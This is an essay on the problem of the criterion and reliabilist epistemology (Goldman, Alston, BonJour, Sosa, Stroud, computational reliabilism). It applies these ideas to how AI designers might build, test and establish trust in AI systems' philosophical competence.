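# Reliabilism and the philosophical competence of AI systems

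## The problem of the criterion and what it means for AI that does philosophy

The problem of the criterion is an old problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Sorting true beliefs from false ones seems to require a criterion, a general standard for identifying correct or justified answers. But testing a proposed criterion seems to require some correct answers to try it on. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, and they conclude that a reasoner can be competent without first getting out of this circle. Their view matters to AI developers, who may want their systems to reason well about philosophy, a subject in which experts disagree on how to judge answers.

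According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, the problem comes from Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which presents it as an issue between two ancient schools, the Academic Sceptics and the Stoics. It was once called "the wheel". Montaigne revived it in the late sixteenth century, and Hegel did so again in the early nineteenth. Philosophers discuss it today mainly because of the American epistemologist Roderick Chisholm, who published a lecture on it in 1973.

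### Chisholm's two questions

Chisholm usually introduced the problem by asking what we know and how we are to decide, in any particular case, whether we know.

Suppose a woman tries to answer the question "What do we know?" by listing what she knows. She writes down that it rained this morning and leaves out what she read in her horoscope. If someone asks why, she will cite the rule that observation is a source of knowledge and horoscopes are not. So she has already used an answer to a second question, "How do we tell whether we know something?" Presumably she got this rule by noticing that observation had led her to truths and horoscopes had not. But she could notice that only if she already had some truths, and she needed the rule to pick those out.

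The problem of the criterion is about where to begin, not what truth is. A person could have a complete theory of the nature of truth and still have no idea which propositions to accept. The same problem arises wherever people theorise. The philosopher Michael DePaul posed it for ethics, where the two questions become "Which of our actions are morally right?" and "What are the criteria of right action?"

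Chisholm thought that only three responses to the problem were possible. One of them, methodism, is to start from a criterion and use it to decide what we know. Chisholm objected that such a criterion would be very broad and, since nothing yet supports it, arbitrary. He also objected that the empiricist criterion he examined in detail would rule out much of what people ordinarily take themselves to know, though he allowed that someone might one day find a better criterion.

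A particularist instead starts from particular things we know and works out a criterion from them. Chisholm chose this approach but said very little in its defense beyond "we do know many things, after all". Robert Amico objected that Chisholm had given no good independent reason to prefer this starting point. His objection seems right, because Chisholm's remark restates the assumption. The weakness goes beyond a failure to persuade opponents, since a particularist who offers reasons for the starting list has either moved to a new list that is equally unsupported or stopped being a particularist.

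The sceptic says that neither question can be answered first, so nobody can answer either. This position also rests on an assumption, though it seems to assume nothing. It assumes that neither question has an independent answer, which the methodist and the particularist deny. Chisholm concluded that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". He preferred particularism as the least bad option because it at least lets epistemology make progress.

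Others dispute his count. Andrew Cling lists eight non-sceptical responses. Several philosophers favour some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person starts with a mix of beliefs and intuitions, then drops some and adds others until the resulting set gives the best overall explanatory picture.

### The designer's version

People who build AI systems face the same circle when they try to make those systems philosophically competent, meaning able to reach correct or well-supported answers to philosophical questions, by whatever method. Some of them have reason to try. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is devoted to the topic and is part of a series on the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

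A designer might begin by writing a specification of good philosophical reasoning. The designer would then have to decide whether the system should give weight to intuitions about imaginary cases, and whether it should prefer a simple moral theory to one that fits common opinion. Philosophers have long disagreed about both questions, so the designer would be taking a side in each dispute.

Training also raises the difficulty, though less visibly. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. A rater who is sure that insects have no moral standing may mark down a careful essay that concludes that they have some. The system then learns the rater's opinion, but the training record doesn't show whether it learned an opinion or a skill.

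It is also hard to test whether an AI is good at philosophy because, unlike in arithmetic, an answer key on a question such as the moral standing of insects would itself be a philosophical position. Testing becomes harder still if the system becomes better at philosophy than the examiner. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, discussed in a podcast episode whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work above one's own level.

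Specifying, training or testing for philosophical competence seems to require a standard of correct philosophy, and what that standard should be is itself a contested philosophical question.

### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has written about this difficulty for years. He calls the missing subject metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it ought to work. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he assumes that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he lists the ways AI development might still go well. People could solve the important problems beforehand and program in the solutions. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program in the method. They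 could have AI systems learn philosophy from humans. They could halt technological progress and deliberate for thousands or millions of years. Or they could build systems that accept correction from their users and keep those users safe until they work out the answers.

The first two routes closely resemble Chisholm's options, one starting from answers and the other from a method. Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on every route. A commenter suggested that humanity may need to solve philosophy only well enough for a fairly good future, which might be much easier than solving it outright. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of that but said he would not want to rely on it.

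In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai argues that philosophy is harder to automate than mathematics because it is what people do with questions for which they have no established method. A proof settles a disagreement between mathematicians, perhaps after a round or two of repairs, but philosophers trade arguments and counterarguments, and possibly no fixed number of rounds is enough. He compares the process to a computer that can keep editing its own output for as long as it runs. If the computer can solve the problem, it will eventually stop editing, but an onlooker cannot tell whether the current output is final.

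Dai also breaks philosophical reasoning into parts to show where machine learning might fail. A philosopher proposes new ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and gradually changes how he does both based on what he has already considered. A system might well learn to imitate the evaluation, but it would have few examples of how philosophers propose ideas, and the gradual change happens in a mental state that no text records. A designer could train a model to judge arguments and then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai allows that this might work, but he sees no way to be confident that it would not end in disaster without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy.

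Dai's best-known comparison is between philosophy and hands. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a post from around January 2024, he noted that image generators drew excellent landscapes but gave people six fingers. Good pictures of hands made up a small share of the training data, just as good philosophy makes up a small share of what language models learn from. But the problem with hands was fixable, because developers could take more photographs, they understood the anatomy, and anyone can spot a sixth finger. Philosophy has no equivalent remedies. Dai later added beneath the post that image generators had become much better at hands. That improvement fits his account of why hands were fixable, but it doesn't test his claim about philosophy.

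A commenter pointed out that the claim that good data are scarce is ambiguous. It could mean that plenty of good philosophy exists and people can recognise it, but someone has to collect it. It could also mean that people have no clear idea of what makes philosophy good, in which case nobody can say that there are good examples to collect. Dai replied that he gave some credence to each. The difference matters because a designer could pay editors to deal with the first difficulty, while the second is the problem of the criterion again.

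Another commenter doubted that the problem was special. He or she argued that systems might acquire philosophical competence by default from the existing literature and human feedback, and that people would not hand decisions to a system they could see was incompetent, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because bad philosophy may still please its readers, which makes it harder to spot than a failed proof. The commenter accepted that evaluation might be hard, but saw this as part of the general problem that training on human approval rewards whatever looks good, and asked why philosophy deserved more worry than, say, economic policy. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He feared more lasting errors, such as a society using new technology to lock in its present values.

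Dai has another reason to expect a lag, which doesn't depend on the nature of philosophy. Companies may spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. He made this argument in the discussion under his 2019 post, replying to someone who had suggested that the gap might shrink instead, since humans are barely capable of philosophy and a machine may therefore have more room to improve on them there. That person had called these intuitions extremely fragile, and neither of them had measurements. The disagreement was still unresolved in June 2026, when Forethought interviewed Dai on topics including whether the wisdom of frontier systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science, and whether anyone needs to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

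In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai estimates from neighbouring fields such as metaethics that solving metaphilosophy "may take at least multiple decades". In a comment elsewhere, Dai asks for an account of the right way to deliberate about values, one so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. It is hard to name a philosophical method that has ever met this standard, yet human philosophers continue to work without one.

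### Checkable and open questions

One reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) replied that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing themselves against reality. The reader also raised the possibility that there is no right way to do philosophy, any more than there are right preferences. Dai said he had considered this possibility himself. If so, some questions have no right answer for a reasoner to reach reliably.

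The appeal to reality works much better for some questions than for others. A checkable question is one whose answer can be confirmed by proof, observation or later events. For example, anyone can check whether 2,027 is prime by trying the divisors. An open question has no agreed check, and most philosophical questions are open. Dai's example is whether our moral circle should include insects. Experiments on insect nervous systems are relevant but don't settle the question, because people disagree about what an experiment would have to find. Some philosophical questions are checkable, often including whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For the rest, a designer has to get evidence from somewhere else. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, has proposed testing systems on checkable questions and then trusting them on open ones.

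### Internalism and externalism

The demand for a criterion rests on internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer cannot discover by reflection. For example, a man may believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia but have long forgotten where he learned it. An internalist looks for something he can still bring to mind, perhaps how firmly he seems to remember it. An externalist can look at the belief's history instead. If he read it in a good atlas and his memory for such facts is reliable, he is justified, even though he can cite neither the atlas nor the reliability of his memory. Internalists find this too generous, because it counts a person as justified even if he has nothing to say when challenged. Externalists answer that the internalist requirement may leave small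 children with hardly any justified beliefs.

On the externalist view, people may already be competent at some philosophy without being able to say what their competence consists in. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* includes a similar argument for optimism: humans presumably know many things about philosophy, and a machine could plausibly mimic whatever allows them to know these things.

Reliabilists, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, propose that a system is philosophically competent if the processes behind its answers produce mostly true ones, whether or not anyone has first justified a criterion. A designer who accepts this can try to build a reliable process now and leave the theory of good philosophy for later.

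## How reliabilism allows competence without a criterion

The sceptic's circle is an argument that nobody has any justified beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives a version about knowledge. A version about justified belief goes as follows.

1. A source of belief, such as eyesight, gives a person justified beliefs only if she is first justified in believing that the source is reliable.
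2. She is justified in believing that a source is reliable only if she first has justified beliefs that some of its outputs are true.
3. She must get those beliefs either from the same source or from another one, and any other source has to meet the same conditions.
4. She has a finite number of sources, so sooner or later she must rely on one whose reliability she is still trying to establish.
5. Therefore none of her sources gives her any justified beliefs.

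Suppose someone checks her eyesight by reaching out to touch the table she seems to see. She now has to establish that touch is reliable. If she does that by watching what her hand is touching, she is relying on eyesight again. Bringing in memory or other people's testimony adds steps, but the justification is still circular.

The argument depends on the word "first" in step 1, the priority premise. Reliabilists deny this premise. They hold that her eyesight gives her justified beliefs as long as it is reliable, even if she has never considered whether it is. Step 2 is then no obstacle, because by the time she asks whether her eyesight is reliable, she already has many justified beliefs she can use to answer.

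According to *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* (Zalabardo, 2006), the Australian philosopher David Armstrong gave this answer to the sceptic in 1973. He held that a simple perceptual judgement, such as that there is a noise outside, is knowledge if a law of nature connects the person's believing it with its being true, even if she has never heard of the law. Her reasons for other beliefs can then end in such judgements, for which she needs no further reasons.

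### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979) developed the best-known reliabilist theory, a general account of justified belief, in *What Is Justified Belief?* He wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using "justified" or related words such as "evident", since an explanation that used them would leave justification unexplained.

Goldman began with older proposals. One was that a belief is justified if the person is unable to doubt it, but a religious fanatic may be unable to doubt his creed. Another was that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Goldman answered this with the story of Humperdink, who learns logic from a man named Elmer Fraud. Fraud teaches that any statement made of at least forty alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink comes across one whose seventh alternative is "I exist". The statement must be true because he exists,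 but he hasn't noticed this connection. He believes the statement because of Fraud's rule, which is a bad reason. Goldman concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on what causes it.

Goldman then compared good causes of belief with bad ones. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce errors, whereas perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. Justification also comes in degrees. A hiker who sees a mountain goat from thirty yards away is better justified in believing that it is a goat than one who glimpses it across a valley, and close looks are right more often than distant glimpses. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, but he said that an imperfect process can still justify beliefs, so justified beliefs can be false.

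By a process he meant a procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. It has to be a general type of procedure, because a single act of thinking can't be right 80 per cent of the time. (One act belongs to many types, with different rates of success, and this generality problem becomes practical when someone has to measure a system's reliability.)

Reasoning needs separate treatment because even the best reasoning can't be expected to produce truths from false premises. Goldman therefore asked only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. His definition has two parts:

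- If a belief comes directly from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, it is justified.
- If a belief comes directly from a process that takes other beliefs as input, it is justified provided that the process is at least conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

Only beliefs covered by these two rules are justified. If a woman sees that the street is wet and infers that it has rained, the first rule covers what she sees and the second covers what she infers. A longer argument applies the second rule repeatedly, and every line of support has to trace back to beliefs that the first rule covers. Goldman called the theory historical because whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to have it, not only on her present state of mind.

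Goldman saw two difficulties. The first concerns wishful thinking. Suppose a kindly demon arranges the world so that people's wishes usually come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, yet few would call the beliefs it produces justified. He offered several solutions, including judging a process only by its success where nobody arranges the world to fit the beliefs, or by its success in the actual world. He wasn't sure which was best. He also suggested that people call a belief justified based on what they think is reliable, and that they may be wrong about this.

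The other difficulty led Goldman to change the theory. Jones remembers being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later made up his memories of it. Jones ignores them and goes on believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, but he doesn't seem justified in trusting it. Goldman chose not to require that Jones have a reliably formed belief that his memory was reliable, partly because animals and small children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. Instead he added that a belief is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led him to give the belief up. Jones could have used such a process by thinking properly about what his parents told him. Goldman admitted that "available" was vague, but he didn't mean that people must always gather more evidence.

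With this addition, the theory requires a person to respond to reasons for doubting a source. It still doesn't require her to show that the source is reliable before using it, so it doesn't include the priority premise.

### Good inference from bad starting points

Conditional reliability matters a great deal in philosophy, where arguments often start from intuitions. Suppose that a philosopher's intuitions are true 60 per cent of the time, that each of her arguments starts from one of them, and that her inferences are 95 per cent conditionally reliable. The share of all her conclusions that she reaches correctly from a true starting point is

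0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57.

She may also reach some truths by luck. Someone who believes that all birds can fly will correctly infer that sparrows can. If a fraction *q* of her arguments from false intuitions have true conclusions, the total share of true conclusions is 0.57 + 0.40*q*, or 0.61 if *q* is one in ten. But we can't infer *q* from her 95 per cent, because conditional reliability covers only cases where the inputs are true.

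Making her inferences perfect would raise the 0.57 only to 0.60. If her inferences stayed the same but her intuitions were 90 per cent accurate, it would rise to about 0.86. If each argument needed two independent intuitions, each true 60 per cent of the time, the figure would fall to about 0.34. Good inference can't correct false intuitions. At most it helps her detect them, since she may notice that two of her intuitions lead to contradictory conclusions. She then knows that at least one of them is false (or that she has made a mistake in her reasoning), but she can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

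Goldman discussed someone in much the same position, a man who reasons soundly from a set of beliefs, some of which are unjustified. Goldman allowed that the man's conclusion is justified in one sense, because he did as well as anyone could from where he started. But he thought this sense had less to do with knowledge, which requires the whole history of a belief to be sound. By that standard, if 60 per cent is too low to count as reliable, none of the philosopher's conclusions is justified, however careful her arguments. An AI system could have the same fault. If its raters disliked essays that took insects seriously, it might pick up an assumption about insects from them and reason impeccably from it.

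A long argument can easily go wrong even when it starts from a truth. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that fourteen steps are all right is just under a half. Goldman's rules would still count the conclusion as justified, because each step is reliable enough on its own. He mentioned this objection in a note and replied that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing the problem. He added that someone who wanted more from the theory might be able to strengthen it. That reply is fair for his purposes, but anyone who means to act on the conclusion of a long philosophical argument needs to know how often such conclusions are true, not just that each step was reliable.

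### Being justified and showing that one is

In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, the American philosopher William Alston distinguished the woman's belief that there is a table in front of her from her belief that she is justified in believing this. She may need evidence about her eyesight to be justified in the second belief, but it doesn't follow that she needs it for the first. Alston argued that people often confuse the two when they ask how she knows her eyesight is reliable and object that, if she can't say, reliabilism seems to have dodged the question.

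Alston found this confusion in the work of another American philosopher, Keith Lehrer. Lehrer held that if something looks red to a man, he can't justifiably conclude that it is red unless he has information that both he and the conditions are normal. Alston agreed that the conditions have to be right, but asked why the man must also know that they are. He compared this to eating. Cardboard wouldn't nourish me, but my dinner may still nourish me even if I don't know whether it is cardboard, because that depends on what it is and not on what I know about it.

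Alston gave the same answer to Sextus Empiricus, whose argument about the criterion he restated. A belief is justified only if some valid principle of justification applies to it. The sceptic adds that the believer must be justified in thinking that there is such a principle, which requires another principle, and so on. Alston replied that the principle only has to exist, so "the regress never gets started." If the believer also claims that she is justified, a principle has to apply to that claim too, but again she doesn't have to establish it first.

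Alston also distinguished being justified from showing that one is justified. In his example, his dog knows that a walk is coming when it sees him getting out its chain, but it can't defend this belief to anyone.

Alston's diagnosis works well against someone who has accepted the priority premise without noticing, but it doesn't refute someone who holds it deliberately. Alston granted that whether there is any unreflective knowledge needs careful consideration. His diagnosis also doesn't answer scepticism about what people are in a position to claim. Wright (2008), in *Internal-External*, distinguishes sceptical arguments that nobody can meet a certain standard from arguments that people are in no position to claim that they have met it, even if they can meet it. He expects sceptical arguments to work against norms for belief in general, not only against knowledge and justified belief, so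 he urges caution about the idea that externalism defuses scepticism. Talvinen (2009), in *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, defends scepticism about what we are in a position to claim, arguing that we may well know most of what we think we know but can't tell whether we do. Reliabilism can answer the claim that nobody has justified beliefs, but it is much less help to someone who wants to announce that a particular source is reliable, as the developer of an AI system may.

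### Is scepticism the only alternative?

James Van Cleve makes a bolder case for externalism by arguing that the alternative is scepticism. If a source can't give us knowledge until we know that it is reliable, then we need knowledge before we can get any, and so we know nothing. If it can, then its reliability helps give us knowledge without our knowing about it, as externalists say. According to Talvinen, Van Cleve accepts that we may then use a source to learn about its own reliability. He thinks that such reasoning is viciously circular only if we have to know the conclusion before we can know the premises, and on an externalist view we don't.

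Coherentists seem to offer a way between the two. They hold that beliefs become justified together, when they form a coherent system, so we come to know that a source is reliable at the same moment as we gain the knowledge it provides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Van Cleve's reply that the coherentist may go through exactly the same steps of reasoning as everyone else. On his view, the only difference is that the coherentist counts the premises as knowledge when the reasoning is finished rather than when it begins, which makes the knowledge no harder to get.

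Bergmann, also an externalist, thinks in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* that this argument attributes to internalists a view that many of them don't hold. Internalists require the believer to be aware of something that supports her belief, but they need not require a further belief about that support. A woman with a headache, for instance, is aware of the pain, and an internalist can say that this awareness is enough to justify her belief that her head hurts. She doesn't also have to judge that pain is a good basis for beliefs about headaches.

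Only a stricter view, which Bergmann calls Strong Awareness Internalism, leads to scepticism. It requires the believer to judge, or at least be able to judge, that what she is aware of counts in favour of her belief. This judgement helps only if it is justified, which requires another judgement about a more complicated matter, and so on without end. Nobody can make infinitely many judgements of growing complexity.

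Bergmann seems to be right about this, which weakens the case for reliabilism. The sceptical argument gives us a reason to drop the priority premise, but moderate internalists can drop it too. So can evidentialists, who make knowledge depend on evidence, if they allow evidence to justify a belief before anyone knows that the evidence is a good guide to the truth. Reliabilism still has a practical attraction for people who build AI systems, because they can at least sometimes measure how often a system is right, whereas finding out whether it is aware of anything is much harder.

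Bergmann also considers the objection that reliabilism lets people claim justification too easily. A crystal-ball gazer can say that his beliefs are justified because his ball is reliable, even though he can't prove it. Bergmann replies that moderate internalists are no better placed. A demon could make someone's beliefs seem to fit her evidence when they don't, and if we ask her how she knows that this isn't happening, her answer will be just as unsatisfying. That puts the two sides level, but it doesn't much help the gazer's customers. According to reliabilism, the crystal ball would be as good as eyesight if it were as reliable, but they still have to find out whether it is.

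### The clairvoyant and Mr Truetemp

So far the objection has been that reliabilists can't prove that our sources are reliable. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour grants that a source may be reliable but denies that this is enough for justification. Zalabardo quotes BonJour's main example, in which Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks that Norman's belief isn't justified, since as far as Norman can tell it has come from nowhere.

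BonJour chose a power as strange as clairvoyance because he hoped nobody would assume that the clairvoyant had background knowledge about it. If we say that a woman on a platform knows a train is coming because she sees it, we probably assume that she also knows that she is seeing it and that her eyes are good. An internalist can credit her knowledge to this background, and telling people to ignore it may not stop it from influencing them.

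Zalabardo grants for the sake of argument that most people would side with BonJour about Norman, but he replies that the example introduces its own distortion. Many of us are convinced that clairvoyance is impossible. We are meant to suppose otherwise when we consider the example, but we may be no better at setting that conviction aside than at forgetting that people usually trust their eyes for good reasons.

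This reply is less convincing against a case that Lehrer made up later. A surgeon implants a device in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp without telling him. It contains an accurate thermometer and a computer that gives him correct thoughts about the temperature. He finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, accepts this, and never wonders why such thoughts occur to him. Lehrer held that Truetemp is right about the temperature but doesn't know what it is. Armstrong had compared a reliable belief to the reading of a good thermometer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and Lehrer made the comparison literal. The device isn't supernatural, so disbelief in magic can't explain our sense that Truetemp lacks knowledge.

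A reliabilist might appeal to the condition that Goldman added for Jones. Most adults have learned that exact figures that pop into their heads are usually wrong. If Truetemp thought about this, he would stop trusting his, so by that condition his belief isn't justified. That may be the right verdict on an ordinary man with an implant. But Lehrer could change the story so that Truetemp has no such experience, and BonJour has already said that Norman has no evidence either way. The reliabilist then has to accept that these men are justified or add something to the theory. People probably want more from a justified believer than reliability.

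People don't always want more than reliability from a source of information. Anyone who knew about the implant could use Truetemp as a good thermometer, while a stranger who didn't know about it would have no reason to believe him. It wouldn't matter much in either case whether Truetemp himself was justified.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa replies to such cases by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animal knowledge is just reliably formed true belief. Reflective knowledge requires animal knowledge plus a coherent set of beliefs that includes a view of how reliable one's own sources are. Truetemp has animal knowledge of the temperature, and Norman has animal knowledge of where the President is. Neither has reflective knowledge, which would explain why people hesitate over both cases.

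Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge lets a reliabilist agree with BonJour and Lehrer that something is missing without returning to the priority premise, because animal knowledge comes first and doesn't require reflective knowledge. Stewart Cohen and Van Cleve object that reflective knowledge is too easy to get. A person can use her eyes to collect truths, conclude from them that her eyes are reliable, and so acquire the view of her own reliability that Sosa requires. This is bootstrapping, which means using a source's own outputs to conclude that the source is reliable. The problem is especially awkward for a machine that reports on itself.

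It is unclear whether AI systems have beliefs, but we can apply the same standards to their answers. Suppose a machine sorts valid arguments from invalid ones and is almost never wrong, but prints only "valid" or "invalid". It has the counterpart of animal knowledge, which is enough to make it competent at this part of philosophy if competence is the ability to reach correct answers by whatever means. Goldman mentions people with extraordinary mental gifts who can't report the computations they carry out, and nobody thinks this makes their answers wrong.

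Some will think this a poor sort of philosophical competence, because people read philosophy largely for the arguments. A machine that printed only "yes" when asked whether insects have moral standing would leave its readers understanding no more than before. That is a good reason to want arguments from it, but it doesn't show that its answer is unreliable, and a machine that does give arguments may still be wrong most of the time. The reasons a system offers also need not be the ones that led to its answer. Alston pointed out that even sophisticated people may be unable to identify the real basis of a belief.

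The better argument for something like reflective knowledge is that reliability varies from one subject to another. A system might be right 95 per cent of the time about whether arguments are valid but 60 per cent of the time about moral standing. If it answers both kinds of question with equal confidence, a user who has seen it do well on validity may trust it too much about the moral standing of insects. A system with an accurate view of its own reliability could warn her. It should at least meet Goldman's condition for Jones by no longer answering confidently on a subject once its users give it good evidence that its training has skewed its answers there.

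The machine needn't have all of this knowledge itself. A thermometer contains no information about its own accuracy, and people rely on it because the manufacturer has tested it. Similarly, a machine could have only the animal kind of competence while its developers knew how reliable it was and on which questions. They would need evidence for that, which they could lack even if the machine were reliable.

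## What designers still need: evidence of reliability, and reliability at which questions

Suppose an AI company has trained a system that answers most philosophical questions correctly. The system is competent by the reliabilist's standard, like Mr Truetemp, even if nobody at the company knows that it is reliable or how to train for reliability.

Knowing that a system is reliable also differs from being able to train for reliability. Suppose a designer learned that her system was right about 90 per cent of moral questions. She still couldn't correct its errors, because training usually needs a verdict on individual answers and she wouldn't know which answers were wrong. If she could learn the accuracy of twenty versions of the system, she could keep the best one, but that is a slow way to improve. A designer may also train for reliability without knowing it. If her raters happen to prefer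 true answers, training on their preferences will tend to make the system more accurate, even if she has no evidence that they do.

### Stroud's objection

Barry Stroud argued in 1989 that externalism leaves anyone who wants to understand human knowledge in an unsatisfying position. His main example, quoted in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Barry Stroud's "Understanding Human Knowledge In General"* (2013), concerns Descartes. Descartes held that God guarantees the truth of whatever people perceive clearly and distinctly, and he tried to prove that God exists so that he could rely on the guarantee. Stroud imagines a Descartes who has become an externalist and no longer needs the proof. If God does guarantee his clear perceptions, this Descartes knows the things he thinks he knows. But he also wants to understand how he knows them, and for that he needs some reason to accept his theory about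 God. Without one, he can say only that he knows these things if the theory is true.

A reliabilist who appeals to good eyesight and memory instead of God can likewise say only "if my faculties are reliable, I know". He might add that he arrived at reliabilism by a reliable process. According to Mattey's *Lecture Notes, UC Davis Philosophy 102, Theory of Knowledge*, Stroud answers that this only moves the problem up a level, since the reliabilist now needs a reason to believe that his process of arriving at theories is reliable.

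Pritchard and Ranalli argue in *On Metaepistemological Scepticism* that Stroud's requirement is on understanding how knowledge is possible, not on having knowledge. He doesn't claim that people must know that they know something in order to know it. They explain his comparison of two externalists, one who relies on perception and one who relies on a crystal ball. Each holds that he has knowledge if his source is reliably connected with the world, and each believes that his own source is. Each might even consult his source about this and be content with the result. Externalists will reply that perception is reliable and crystal balls are not, but that doesn't help someone who, like the customers of Bergmann's gazer, has yet to find out which source to trust.

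Sosa thinks that externalists can say more than Stroud allows. If they believe that perception is reliable, and that they have knowledge if it is, they can conclude that they have knowledge. Fernández Vargas (2018), in *The 'Conditional Position Problem' for epistemic externalism*, considers this reply in connection with a problem that he distinguishes from Stroud's. He objects that people who are still asking whether they have good grounds to believe that perception is reliable can't use that belief as a premise, because they would be treating a question as closed while claiming to investigate it. Whatever this objection shows about perception, it applies well to AI companies. Engineers who are convinced that their system is reliable may reason as Sosa suggests, but a regulator who has yet to decide whether it is reliable can't use the engineers' conviction as a premise.

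Stroud's own argument might seem to exempt regulators and designers from the difficulty he raises. He says it arises because theorists of human knowledge are themselves human, and that it would not arise if we studied only another group of knowers. Designers are not among the machines they study, so they can check a system's sums with a calculator and its forecasts against later events without assuming that the system is reliable.

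But people deciding whether to rely on a machine have a choice that Descartes didn't have. We can't stop using our eyes while we wait for proof that they are reliable. If they are reliable, we still know things, and we lack only the understanding that Stroud wanted. A hospital ethics board considering an AI adviser can decline to use it. Telling the board that the adviser's answers are justified if the adviser is reliable doesn't help, because the board needs to find out whether the adviser is reliable.

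Reliabilism itself explains why the board shouldn't trust the adviser and hope for the best, since the board's beliefs also come from a process. Suppose that there are ten advisers on the market, and that one is right 95 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. A board that picked an adviser at random and believed all its answers would be right about 55 per cent of the time. That is a poor way to form beliefs, even for a board that happened to pick the good adviser. (Someone could object that this lucky board's process was believing that particular adviser, which is right 95 per cent of the time. Both descriptions fit, which is the generality problem again.)

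The designer also lacks independent checks on open questions. Fernández Vargas distinguishes abilities that people can test by other means from those they can test only by using them. Anyone can test Mary's arithmetic with a calculator, but every test of perception uses perception. People can compare a machine's opinions about the moral standing of insects with human judgement, but they have little except more human judgement with which to test human judgement on such questions. The designer is then left with a conditional much like Stroud's: if our philosophical judgement is reliable, we have reason to think the machine is too.

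### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers of science have applied reliabilism directly to computers. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) develop a version for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A large simulation goes through too many steps for anyone to inspect them all, even with complete access to the machine. If people had to inspect every step before they could justifiably believe the result, they would have to give up on most simulations. Durán and Formanek instead propose that a researcher's belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

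So far this is Goldman's theory applied to computer simulations. But Durán and Formanek add a requirement that Goldman rejected. A researcher can know something through a reliable simulation without first justifying the simulation, but if she thinks a procedure for checking simulations is reliable, she has to give reasons. They illustrate why with a model of housing segregation that starts from random positions. If the program that generates the positions isn't really random, nobody should trust the results, so the reliability of the simulation depends on the reliability of something else. They admit they can't say where this chain of dependence ends.

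They defend the extra requirement by arguing that ordinary reliabilism can't explain why scientists check their methods. That seems unfair, because scientists check their methods to find out whether they are reliable, and Alston's distinction between being justified and showing that one is justified allows for that. Still, the requirement suits designers, who do have to show that their systems are reliable. It also means that computational reliabilism escapes the sceptic's circle only for the person who believes a result, since anyone who has to vouch for the method must still look for reasons to trust it.

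Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. He also requires its makers to have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators", such as tests, expert knowledge and scientific debate. He counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand. By reliability he means a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record so far.

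Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions. Durán reports a score of 0.954 and takes this to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, though the score is an AUC, which measures the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. He still considers the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connected faces with any accepted theory of crime.

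Goldman's theory doesn't support this verdict so directly. A process that sorted nearly everybody correctly would be reliable even if it had no connection with criminology. A better objection is that a high score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence that the network would sort other people correctly, and the lack of any plausible link between faces and crime makes that evidence weaker. Durán tends to conflate what makes an algorithm reliable with what gives people reason to think it is. Designers should keep the two apart and treat the indicators as evidence of reliability, because a careful team with good experts can still build a system that is usually wrong, and a careless team may build a reliable one by luck.

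### The indicators applied to philosophy

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán groups a longer list under technical performance, scientific practice and social assessment. Most were devised with science in mind, and some are much harder to obtain for philosophy.

Verification means checking that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Developers can check that training ran as they intended, and a proof checker can confirm a system's formal derivations. But a simulation's code is supposed to solve specific equations, and nobody has equations for good philosophy, so a developer could verify every line of code in a system that reasons badly about ethics.

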